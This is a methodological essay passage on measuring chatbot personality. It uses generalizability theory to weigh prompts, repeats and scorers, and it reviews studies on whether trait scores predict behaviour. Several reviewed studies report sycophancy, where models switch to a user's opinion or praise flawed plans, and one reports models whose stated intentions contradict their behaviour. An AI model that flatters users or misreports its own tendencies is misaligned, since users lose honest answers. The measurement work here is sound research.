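A chatbot's score can vary between answers to the same prompt and between different prompts. A tester who knows the size of both effects can calculate how many prompts a conclusion needs and how many answers to collect for each. The method comes from educational and psychological testing, where examiners similarly choose between setting more essay questions and hiring more markers.

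### Splitting the error by source

Classical test theory puts all error into one term, while generalizability theory divides it among sources such as the question, the occasion and the marker. The psychologists Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963, according to *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981). Most researchers date the theory to a 1972 book that the three wrote with Harinder Nanda, although *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) notes that the book grew out of research done mainly in the 1960s.

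Generalizability theory treats a score as one of many observations that the tester would have accepted equally well. The universe score is the average of all these observations. For a chatbot, this is the average rating across every answer it might give to every prompt of the kind the tester is interested in.

Suppose several models answer the same prompts several times each. Every rating is then a sum:

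rating = overall average + model + prompt + model-by-prompt + residual

The model term is how much more agreeable a model's answers are than other models', averaged over all prompts. The prompt term is how much agreeableness a prompt brings out in all models alike. For example, a question about a nervous friend gets more sympathy than one about a sauce. The model-by-prompt term covers a model's particular response to a prompt, such as unusual stiffness when a user asks about medication. The residual is whatever changes when the same model answers the same prompt again, including any inconsistency in the scoring.

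The variances of these terms are the variance components σ²(m), σ²(p), σ²(mp) and σ²(e). If a tester uses n(p) prompts and collects n(s) answers to each, the error in comparing models is

error variance = σ²(mp)/n(p) + σ²(e)/(n(p)·n(s))

The prompt component σ²(p) is missing because every model answers the same prompts, so an unusually warm prompt raises all the scores equally. The generalizability coefficient is

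coefficient = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + error variance)

Like reliability, it is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects real differences between them.

### A worked example

As an illustration, this example uses variance components of σ²(m) = 0.04, σ²(mp) = 0.09 and σ²(e) = 0.16. On a 1-to-5 agreeableness scale, the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4. With five transcripts from one prompt, the error variance is 0.09 + 0.16/5 = 0.122, and the coefficient is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.122), or about 0.25.

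The table gives the results for several designs. Its last column shows the chance of ranking two randomly chosen models correctly, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Transcripts per model | Prompts | Coefficient | Standard error | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 88% |
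| 50 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 89% |

Five answers to five different prompts are more informative than 100 answers to one prompt. Adding a prompt reduces both parts of the error, because n(p) divides both, while another answer to the same prompt reduces only the part due to random sampling. With a single prompt, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.31 (0.04/0.13), however many answers the tester collects.

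Repeats can still be worthwhile if new prompts are expensive to write and check. If a new prompt costs c(p) and each answer costs c(s) to collect and score, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is

n(s) = √[(σ²(e)/σ²(mp)) × (c(p)/c(s))]

With the illustrative components, the formula gives four answers per prompt if a prompt costs nine times as much as an answer. If they cost the same, it gives 1.3, so one answer per prompt is about right.

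With five prompts and one answer to each, the standard error is 0.22. If the tester already knows the variance components, the 95% range is 1.96 times this, or 0.44 either way. If the tester has to estimate the spread from the model's five scores, after subtracting each prompt's average score across many models, the multiplier rises to 2.78 and the range to about 0.62 either way, because an estimate from five values is itself uncertain.

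On five shared prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32, so the gap of 0.3 between model A's 4.6 and model B's 4.3 is too small to rank them. The tester would need about 45 shared prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 0.3.

### Estimating the components

A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study uses them to predict the precision of other designs. Suppose each of ten models answers each of ten prompts five times. The tester first calculates the variance of repeated answers within each combination of model and prompt, which gives σ²(e) = 0.16.

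The tester then averages the five answers for each combination of model and prompt, and removes the general effects of each. The remaining variance should be about 0.122. Random sampling contributes 0.16/5 = 0.032 of this, which leaves 0.09 for σ²(mp). The ten models' overall averages should have a variance of about 0.052. Subtracting the error, 0.122/10, leaves 0.04 for σ²(m).

A study with only one answer to each prompt can't separate σ²(mp) from σ²(e). It can still estimate their sum, 0.25, which is enough to predict the precision of other designs with one answer per prompt.

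Some studies merge components that must be separate for this calculation. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, includes a formula for deciding whether an audit needs more repeats or more models. But the components it reports come from a simpler analysis with one effect for each combination of model and prompt, so they can't distinguish a model's general tendency from its response to a particular prompt.

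Having few models is also a problem, because σ²(m) is then estimated from only a few values. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (different set-ups around the model). The coefficient was 0.25, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. The study projected a coefficient of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, though this projection depends on the same uncertain estimate.

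### Values from real models

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) estimated all four components in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt and collecting 100 answers to each version from each model. A program then rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variation in originality, prompts for 36%, the model-by-prompt term for 12%, and random sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 51%, 4%, 11% and 34%, in the same order.

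Putting these values into the formula gives much higher coefficients than the illustrative ones:

| Design | Illustrative agreeableness | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 answers to 1 prompt | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 100 answers to 1 prompt | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 5 answers to 5 prompts | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 50 answers to 50 prompts | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Five prompts with one answer each still worked better than 100 answers to one prompt. The coefficients would probably not be as high for agreeableness, though. The models ranged from a small one with 12 billion parameters to Gemini 3 Pro, so they may have differed more in creativity than leading assistants differ in agreeableness. All ten prompts also asked about the same plastic bottle, and questions about different topics, such as landlords, sauces and history, would probably produce a larger model-by-prompt component.

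Personality questionnaires suggest much smaller differences between models. In tests by Zierahn and colleagues, these differences accounted for only 3% of the variation. If the same were true of single answers to ordinary prompts, and all other variation were error, reaching a coefficient of 0.8 would take about 130 prompts, compared with 25 under the illustrative components.

Contreras collected human ratings of guardedness and other chatbot traits, which is closer to a person reading transcripts. Each chatbot's ratings covered 7 to 19 different answers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising their reliability to 0.8 would take about 90 ratings per chatbot for guardedness, instead of about 37, and 330 for deference. The numbers needed are probably higher, because Contreras split the ratings at random to estimate reliability, so the two halves often included ratings of the same answer.

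Contreras's results also show that asking models the same questions more times reveals little about how they would answer new ones. When he split the 30 runs of his questionnaire into two halves, the models' scores from each half correlated at 0.965 or higher on every trait. But when he tested the same tendencies with short scenarios, in which the models chose what they would do, their ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire's direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07.

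Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to use a fixed budget on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of a plan based on estimated error components, which added new questions first. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all the measured sources of error. The gap is even larger in the illustrative example, where treating 100 answers to one prompt as independent evidence about the model gives a standard error of 0.04, when the real one is 0.30.

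The model component, σ²(m), can be large even if the models do not differ in agreeableness. The preference for high or low numbers that Meyer and colleagues found in questionnaire answers also raises it, so the coefficient can be high even if the score measures something other than agreeableness. In ordinary answers, a consistent habit such as writing at length can have the same effect if raters give it higher scores.

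The model-by-prompt component can also be a study's main interest. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. They treat a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings as bias and its particular responses to individual words as its individuality. These responses accounted for 17% of the variation on average. A model's responses on one scale were easier to predict from its own responses on other scales than from other models' responses.

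Prompt-specific variation in a model's behavior counts as error in a single agreeableness score, because the score is supposed to describe the model across all prompts. But a tester looking for the "if... then..." patterns that Mischel and Shoda studied in children wants to measure that variation, which requires repeated answers to each prompt. Without repeats, the tester can't tell whether a model is stiff whenever someone asks about medication or just happened to give one stiff answer.

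### Ranking models and stating a score

"Model A is more agreeable than model B" is a relative conclusion. "Model A's agreeableness is 4.6" is an absolute one, and it needs more prompts. If the tester happens to choose five questions that call for sympathy, every model's score rises. The ranking is unaffected, but each individual score is too high. The error in an absolute score therefore includes the differences between prompts:

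absolute error variance = σ²(p)/n(p) + σ²(mp)/n(p) + σ²(e)/(n(p)·n(s))

Suppose σ²(p) is 0.15, which is also an invented value. With five prompts and one answer to each, the standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.28, and the 95% range widens from ±0.62 to ±0.79. In Haase and colleagues' results, including the differences between prompts would lower the five-prompt coefficient for originality from 0.90 to 0.78.

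Rankings lose their advantage when the models answer different prompts. If one blogger tests model A with five questions and another tests model B with five others, the standard error of the difference between the models' scores is 0.40, compared with 0.32 when both models answer the same five. The bloggers may also have chosen different kinds of questions, which would make the comparison even less reliable.

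Scorers cause the same problem if some give higher ratings than others. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had language models from several providers score the same material. It counts such differences as error whenever researchers compare scores with a fixed threshold or across studies that used different scoring models.

Differences between scorers can be large. Messing had three language models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Some judges gave higher scores overall than others, which accounted for 44% of the error variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Using three judges and three wordings of the scoring prompt, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49% and took nine judgments per response instead of one. Running every combination of five wordings and three judges eight times took 120 judgments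 per response and reduced the standard error by only a further 5%. Adding a second or third scorer is therefore a much more efficient way to reduce error than running the same one repeatedly.

### Choosing the prompts

The calculation treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger set, and its result applies only to that set. A tester therefore has to define the set, for example as "requests for everyday advice, in English, from calm users, through the company's public website". Five prompts drawn from that set provide much less evidence about angry users or long programming tasks than about other requests in the set.

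The range also affects how many prompts the tester needs. Suppose limiting it to complaint letters reduces σ²(mp) from 0.09 to 0.03 and leaves the other components unchanged. The coefficient for five prompts with one answer each then rises from 0.44 to 0.51. The measurement is more precise, but it describes only how the model writes complaint letters.

A tester who asks about the landlord in five different wordings has sampled only one situation. A standard error calculated from the differences between those wordings would greatly overstate how precisely the result describes the model in general. On the knowledge test, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the error variance in the average score, while differences between wordings of the instructions accounted for less than 3%.

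A few hand-picked prompts also give a poor estimate of how much the choice of prompt affects scores. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting strategies as a sample from "a broader universe of commonly used strategies". This makes the intended range clear, but three strategies are too few to estimate reliably how much scores vary across it.

The safest approach is to list the kinds of request in the intended range, estimate how common each is, and draw prompts at random in those proportions. To study a company's actual users, testers could sample from its logs, with permission and with personal details removed. They can include extra prompts that give a model room to show agreeableness or its opposite, since such prompts improve personality measurement in people. They should then weight the results back to the intended proportions, or the score will describe a more emotional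 set of conversations than the model usually has.

### Why matching profiles can mislead

Some testers check stability by measuring a model's profile twice and correlating the two sets of five trait scores. If most assistants score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, even two different assistants will have similar profiles, so a high correlation would not by itself show that a model has a stable personality.

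The following invented scores show the problem:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, five prompts | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Model A, five other prompts | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Model B | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Average assistant | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Model A's two profiles correlate at 0.99. But its first profile also correlates at 0.99 with model B's, because neuroticism is far below the other traits in every row. After we subtract the average assistant's scores, the correlation between A's two profiles drops to −0.03, so the original match came entirely from the pattern that assistants share.

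Real models share such a pattern, including the larger ones tested by Tosato and colleagues. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, nine models answered seven questionnaires, and their average scores were well above the midpoint for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism).

A correlation over five numbers is also a weak test, because two sets of five unrelated random numbers correlate above 0.5 about one time in five. Some models also resemble each other even after the average profile is subtracted. When Contreras expressed each model's scores relative to the average of all 25 models, the self-descriptions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 still correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Two profiles of the same model should therefore match each other more closely than they match the profiles of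 other models, including the most similar ones.

In the study of nine models, each model answered the questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. A classifier trained on the other runs could identify which model had produced a new run from its answers 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. The models therefore differed consistently from one another, despite their shared pattern.

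However, every run used the same 157 questions, so the program could have recognised a model by its unusual answers to a few of them. Identifying models in one language from their answers in the other was harder, and accuracy fell to at most 78%, but the questions were still translations of the same 157. A test of general traits would split the prompts randomly into two halves and calculate each model's profile from each half. If the profiles reflect general traits, then after subtracting the average profile, two halves from the same model should match better than halves from different models.

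### A procedure for five transcripts

Someone with only five transcripts can still get a score with an honest margin of error:

1. Count the different prompts. If some transcripts answer the same prompt, average their scores first so that each prompt counts once. If all five answer the same prompt, limit the conclusion to that prompt. Five answers from a single conversation are also weaker evidence than five from separate conversations.

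2. Describe the range of uses that the prompts represent, and record the model version, the date and any known system prompt. Leave out traits that the prompts gave the model little chance to show.

3. Have at least two scorers rate the answers independently, without knowing which model wrote them. At least one scorer should be a person. Average their ratings for each answer.

4. Calculate the standard deviation of the prompt scores, divide it by the square root of the number of prompts, and multiply by 2.78 for five prompts, 3.18 for four or 4.30 for three. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 average 4.6 and have a standard deviation of 0.55, so the 95% range is 0.68 either way. The model's average on similar prompts could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.9 to the top of the scale. This range is approximate, because ratings near the top of a scale do not follow a bell curve.

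5. Do not treat five identical scores as perfect precision. A model that is curt on 45% of similar prompts would still give five courteous answers in a row about one time in 20.

6. To compare the model with another assistant, give both the same prompts. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, and apply the calculation in step 4 to the five differences. If the range around the average difference includes zero, the transcripts do not establish which model is more agreeable.

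7. If there is time to collect more answers, ask new questions from the same range instead of repeating the old ones. With the illustrative components, 20 more prompts with one answer each would raise the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.80. Asking the original five questions four more times would take just as many answers and raise it only to 0.62.

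## Whether a model's text scores predict its other behaviour

The seventh premise is that a score predicts what a model does in situations the scorer never saw. Suppose the chatbot that scored 4.6 for agreeableness later spends three hours repairing a spreadsheet for an impatient user. If the score reflects a lasting trait, the chatbot should stay patient. The prediction is less clear when a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, because an agreeable chatbot might give in or might kindly keep to its answer.

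### What a score should agree with

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari et al., 2023) tests models' personality scores for three standard kinds of validity. A score has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it correlates much less with measures of other traits. It has criterion validity if it correlates with outcomes that theory links to the trait. In people, for example, high agreeableness tends to go with low aggression. The seventh premise requires predictive validity, which is criterion validity for behaviour that comes later or in a different setting.

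It is hard to choose an outcome, or criterion, for testing whether a chatbot's text scores predict its other behaviour. A second questionnaire is easy to give, but a model that tends to pick high numbers on one questionnaire will probably do so on the other. Using the same program to score more of the model's text has a similar problem, because a program that wrongly counts politeness as agreeableness will repeat the error. A better criterion is behaviour that someone can count without judging personality, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

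Measuring a correlation also requires scores that differ, which researchers can get by comparing many models, giving one model many personality instructions, or running one model repeatedly under slightly different settings. Only comparing many models tests whether a model that writes more agreeably than another also behaves more agreeably. Such comparisons are rare because there are few distinct models. Contreras's study of 25 models is an exception, and it found almost no relation between the models' questionnaire rankings and their choices in short scenarios.

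### Instructed traits in questionnaires and posts

Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Each model answered them under 1,250 combinations of short biographies and question wordings. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. Scores for different traits correlated at about 0.42, so the traits overlapped considerably. For a version of Llama 2 70B that had not been trained to follow instructions, the average correlation between the two questionnaires was zero.

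Two questionnaires can agree because a model answers both with the same response habits, so the study also had four models (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) write social media posts. Each prompt set one of five traits to one of nine levels, using phrases such as "extremely unaltruistic", and added one of 50 short biographies, for a total of 2,250 prompts. Flan-PaLM was to write 100 posts for each prompt, and the other models 500 each.

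Apply Magic Sauce, a research program that estimates personality from text, scored the posts. Its developers had trained it on a private dataset of people's social media updates, which the language models are unlikely to have seen. The posts' scores correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 for people in Park and colleagues' study.

The posts also followed the instructions closely. The table shows rank correlations, which compare the order of the instructed levels with the order of the text scores:

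| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires measure latent personality levels that also show in the models' behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the same instruction shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. GPT-4o's instructed level of agreeableness correlated at 0.96 with its questionnaire score and at 0.89 with its text score. If the instruction were the only link between the two scores, they would still correlate at about 0.85 (0.96 × 0.89) across those prompts, even if the model had no agreeableness of its own.

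The instructions also produced a far wider range of scores than ordinary assistants show. GPT-4o's median agreeableness score on the questionnaire rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.66 at the highest, while the averages of the four models Huang and colleagues tested ranged only from 4.07 to 4.30.

When models differ less in their trait levels, their text scores correlate less with their questionnaire scores, even if the scorer works equally well. At a correlation of 0.67, the variance in text scores explained by the questionnaire is 0.81 times the remaining variance. If the standard deviation of the models' trait levels were a quarter as large and the noise stayed the same, this ratio would fall to 0.81/16, or 0.05, and the correlation to about 0.22.

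The posts are still a useful test of the scorer, because a program that missed the effects of such extreme instructions would have no chance of detecting subtle differences between assistants. But they were easy to score compared with advice about a landlord, because the prompt told the models to make each post "reflect the person's character and description" and because Facebook posts are the kind of text the program was trained on.

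### Life stories from real people's profiles

Serapio-García and colleagues built personalities from lists of adjectives, while Wigler and colleagues based their generated life stories on real people's questionnaire profiles. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each profile into a description of about 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 then answered 24 life-story questions as that person.

When a model scored the descriptions directly, its scores correlated with the original profiles at 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the stories, so the stories kept most of the information in the descriptions. No sentence in the stories closely matched a questionnaire item. With biographical details removed, two models correctly picked a story's source from five personality descriptions 79% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

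Wigler and colleagues then compared the stories with how the same people behaved in real three-minute conversations. Language models rated both kinds of text from 248 people on ten features, such as warmth and dominance. The correlations between the two averaged 0.18, and the correlation for warmth was 0.16. Wigler and colleagues describe nine of the ten correlations as significant, but only five meet the threshold they set to allow for ten tests.

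Even these weak correlations may overstate how well the profiles predicted conversation. The model that wrote the descriptions also received biographical facts from the participants' conversation transcripts. If someone had talked about a recent divorce, both the story and the conversation could seem vulnerable for that reason alone. The test also concerns the behaviour of the people being imitated, so it provides little evidence about how GPT-4.1 behaves as itself.

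The three models that wrote stories without an assigned profile also answered the questionnaire as themselves. Comparing their story and questionnaire scores comes closer to testing an ordinary chatbot. The scores roughly agreed on extraversion. Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.3 on the questionnaire and 4.1 on its story, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4.8 and 4.7. On emotionality, a HEXACO trait that includes anxiety, the models scored 1.0 to 1.3 on the questionnaire, near the bottom of the scale, and 1.2 to 1.7 points higher on their stories.

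The two methods therefore give different results for how anxious these models seem. Some of the difference may come from the task, since a life story needs setbacks and worries to be believable. With only three models, we can't tell whether stories and questionnaires would generally rank models in the same order.

### Continuing students' essays

A model's text profile can also change completely within a single task. Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025), in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, used more than 2,000 stream-of-consciousness essays by students with known Big Five profiles. They gave two small models the first half of each essay and asked for 24 more sentences in the same style. Only one of the two prompts included the student's traits.

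The models were Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on a Llama model of the same size. The DeepSeek model often wrote a continuation, reasoned about it, and then wrote another, so the study scored both versions. The scorer was a publicly available classifier built on BERT, which rates each trait from 0 to 1. The table gives its average scores for two traits:

| Text | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
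|---|---|---|
| Students' own writing | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Llama, traits not given | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama, traits given | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek before reasoning, traits not given | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek after reasoning, traits not given | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek before reasoning, traits given | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek after reasoning, traits given | 0.32 | 0.96 |

When the prompt included the traits, the DeepSeek model's scores went from very extraverted and disagreeable to the reverse. Someone using these scores to predict how the model would treat an impatient user would make opposite predictions from two versions of the same continuation.

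All the model scores show either extraversion near 0.9 and agreeableness near 0.3, or the reverse. If the classifier were detecting two separate traits, we would expect some other combinations, so it may be reacting to one feature of the text that raises one score and lowers the other. Dzhubaeva and colleagues warn that the classifier reads at most 512 tokens at once, so they averaged its scores over chunks of longer texts without checking that this preserved the results. They also say that some of the model's reasoning may have slipped into the text they scored.

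Openness was lower in every model condition (0.18 to 0.30) than in the students' writing (0.49). This is the study's most consistent result, and the study links it to models' preference for orderly text. It does not show that either model would be less curious or inventive on another task, because the study measured only the continuations.

### What models report and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared personality scores with behaviour that did not need a personality scorer. They gave 12 instruction-trained models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a Big Five questionnaire and a test of self-regulation. The models then did four kinds of task:

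- **Risk-taking:** The model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would cost points.
- **Social bias:** It matched names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** It answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then reviewed each answer and stated its confidence again. The researchers compared its confidence with its accuracy, and the two confidence ratings with each other.
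- **Sycophancy:** It answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. It counted as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side.

The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of the relation between each trait and task. About 24% of the relations in the models were statistically significant, and only 52% of these went in the predicted direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreeableness was the best trait, with 62% of all its relations in the predicted direction, but this was not clearly above chance either. The only model clearly above chance was Qwen3 235B, at 82%.

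The share of significant results is well above the 5% expected by chance. Traits and behaviour may therefore be related within individual models, but in directions that differ from model to model. If so, a high agreeableness score would be a poor predictor of an unfamiliar model's behaviour, even if it helped predict the behaviour of a model already studied.

Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable. Questionnaire scores for agreeableness rose sharply, but the effect on sycophancy was small, ranging from slightly negative to weakly positive depending on how the instruction was worded. They conclude that such instructions change how models describe themselves much more than how they act.

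This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The study compared trait scores with task behaviour across 27 runs of the same model, using three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. These settings are unlikely to make a model much more or less agreeable, so the scores may have contained little real variation to relate to behaviour.

Sycophancy is also a questionable test of agreeableness. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) argues for a link on the grounds that agreeable people avoid conflict, value harmony and are willing to compromise their own positions. But the BFI-2 divides agreeableness into compassion, respectfulness and trust, and none of these requires someone to change their mind about a moral dilemma. Developers may also train assistants to be courteous and to resist pressure, which would weaken any link between agreeableness and sycophancy.

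Wigler and colleagues add that Han's team used one-sentence personality descriptions, and tasks on which people's results correlate with their traits at only about 0.10 to 0.20. Longer descriptions might change behaviour more. The life stories do not settle this, since they show that a detailed description affects what a model writes about a character's past, which is very different from what the model does in the 32-card task.

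### Questions about one behaviour

A broad trait may be the wrong predictor for a specific act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared Big Five scores with questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour, which measure attitudes and intentions towards one particular action. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the narrower item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed 0.20.

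The study tested 11 models on versions of the same four tasks, with about 54 combinations of settings and questions per model. It sometimes gave the questionnaire and the task in one conversation and sometimes in two. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement correlated with its own behaviour in the other:

| Task | Narrow questionnaire, one conversation | Narrow questionnaire, separate conversations | Behaviour with itself |
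|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The Big Five did not exceed 0.07 on any of the first three tasks. In a shared conversation, only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were statistically significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance. Two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

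The results from a single conversation exaggerate how well the narrow questionnaires predict behaviour. Their questions described a way of acting, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models that had just evaluated it tended to adopt it, so the questions worked partly as instructions. Predicting how a chatbot will behave with real users requires testing in separate conversations. In those tests, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour.

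The last column helps to explain why sycophancy was unpredictable. A model's sycophancy after the questionnaire was unrelated to its sycophancy without it, so there was no stable difference between settings for any score to predict. Social bias, by contrast, was almost perfectly repeatable, but models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, so a user who took the stated intention at face value would make the wrong prediction. The study compares these models with people who try to suppress a bias.

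Specific wording also has an advantage in instructions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tried to set models' risk tolerance using Big Five descriptions, statements about risky choices, and labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person". All three worked, with rank correlations of 0.88 for the Big Five and 0.92 to 0.93 for the others, which suggests that personality instructions can affect behaviour. But the Big Five descriptions produced a smaller range of risk tolerance and unintentionally changed how the models learned during the task.

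### Counting the behaviour itself

A tester who already knows which behaviour matters can skip the questionnaire and measure that behaviour directly. To measure flattery, for example, they could write 200 prompts in which a user proudly presents a flawed plan, and count how often the model praises the plan without mentioning the flaw. If the model does this 60 times, the rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A company can act on this rate more easily than on an agreeableness score of 4.6, which might go up when the flattery gets worse.

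Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, took this approach with 20 patterns of behaviour, including organisation, obedience and financial risk-taking. They wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible options, neither obviously better, so a model could not score well just by picking the respectable answer. In some scenarios the model said what it would do itself. In others it gave everyday advice, recommended a strategy for a task, or carried the task out.

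When scenarios of one type were split in half, the profiles from the two halves correlated at 0.93. Some of this agreement could come from the pattern that assistants share, because the correlation compares whole profiles. Profiles of the same model from different types of scenario correlated at 0.76 on average. The correlation was highest between the two kinds of advice, at 0.89, and was only 0.63 between first-person choices and tasks.

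On average, the rate for a single pattern differed by 23 percentage points between the types of scenario where a model's rate was highest and lowest. Part of this difference is noise, since chance alone would produce an average range of about 16 points if each rate came from 40 scenarios and the true rate were always 50%. The correlations between profiles from different types of scenario are better evidence that context matters, because they are well below the agreement within one type.

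The most relevant result for text scores is the difference between what a model advises and what it does when given a task. The five answers about landlords, sauces and nervous friends are mostly advice, and a model that recommends careful planning may plan less carefully when it does the work itself. Liu and colleagues did not measure agreeableness, so the size of this difference for warmth or patience is unknown.

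Questionnaire scores for the same patterns differed from the models' behaviour by an average of 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest gap, 48 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often scored higher on the questionnaire than in their behaviour. These gaps are hard to interpret, because a questionnaire average of 60 out of 100 does not imply that a model will choose one option in 60% of scenarios. Correlating the two measures across models for each pattern would have been a fairer test.

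Even a narrow measure, such as a single rate of "flattery", can combine behaviours that users would want to treat differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which people use to rate a model's side of conversations about personal and moral topics, has a general sycophancy factor and three distinct parts. It distinguished chatbots designed to be more sycophantic from those designed to be less so, and showed that some parts of sycophancy do not put users off.

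### When a broad trait could be more useful

The counterargument for broad traits is that nobody can write a separate test for every behaviour in advance. A valid agreeableness score would help predict patience, fairness and tact, all of which are hard to predict from how often a model flatters users.

A weak correlation with each behaviour can become a fairly strong one with their average. Suppose a trait score correlates at 0.2 with each of 20 behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at 0.1 with one another. The correlation between the score and the average of the 20 is then

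0.2 × √[20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)] ≈ 0.53

Epstein used the same reasoning to defend human traits. By that reasoning, the comparison in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* is somewhat unfair to the Big Five, because the study checked one behaviour at a time. But averaging can't create a relation where none exists. If the correlation with each behaviour is 0.06, close to the best Big Five results in that study, the same formula gives a correlation of only 0.16 with the average.

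Some evidence from inside a model supports the idea that one broad tendency can affect many behaviours. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they looked for one feature per Big Five trait that was more active in text describing one end of the trait than in text describing the other. They then strengthened or reversed each feature while the model was running.

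In scenarios that asked for advice, strengthening the extraversion feature raised the share of extraverted choices from 45% to 66%, and reversing it lowered the share to 40%. Openness hardly changed, ranging from 52% to 54%. The same features also affected performance on separate tests of social ability. The model did better at managing anger with the agreeableness feature strengthened than with it reversed, but worse on several tasks that required it to assert itself or get things done. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreeable people show similar strengths and weaknesses.

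The experiment shows that one internal change can push several behaviours in a trait-like direction, but not that ordinary differences between models follow the same direction. Zhang and colleagues also chose features partly because those features changed the model's text in the expected way, so some shift in similar scenarios was likely. The effects on social ability are more informative, but they come from a single small model.

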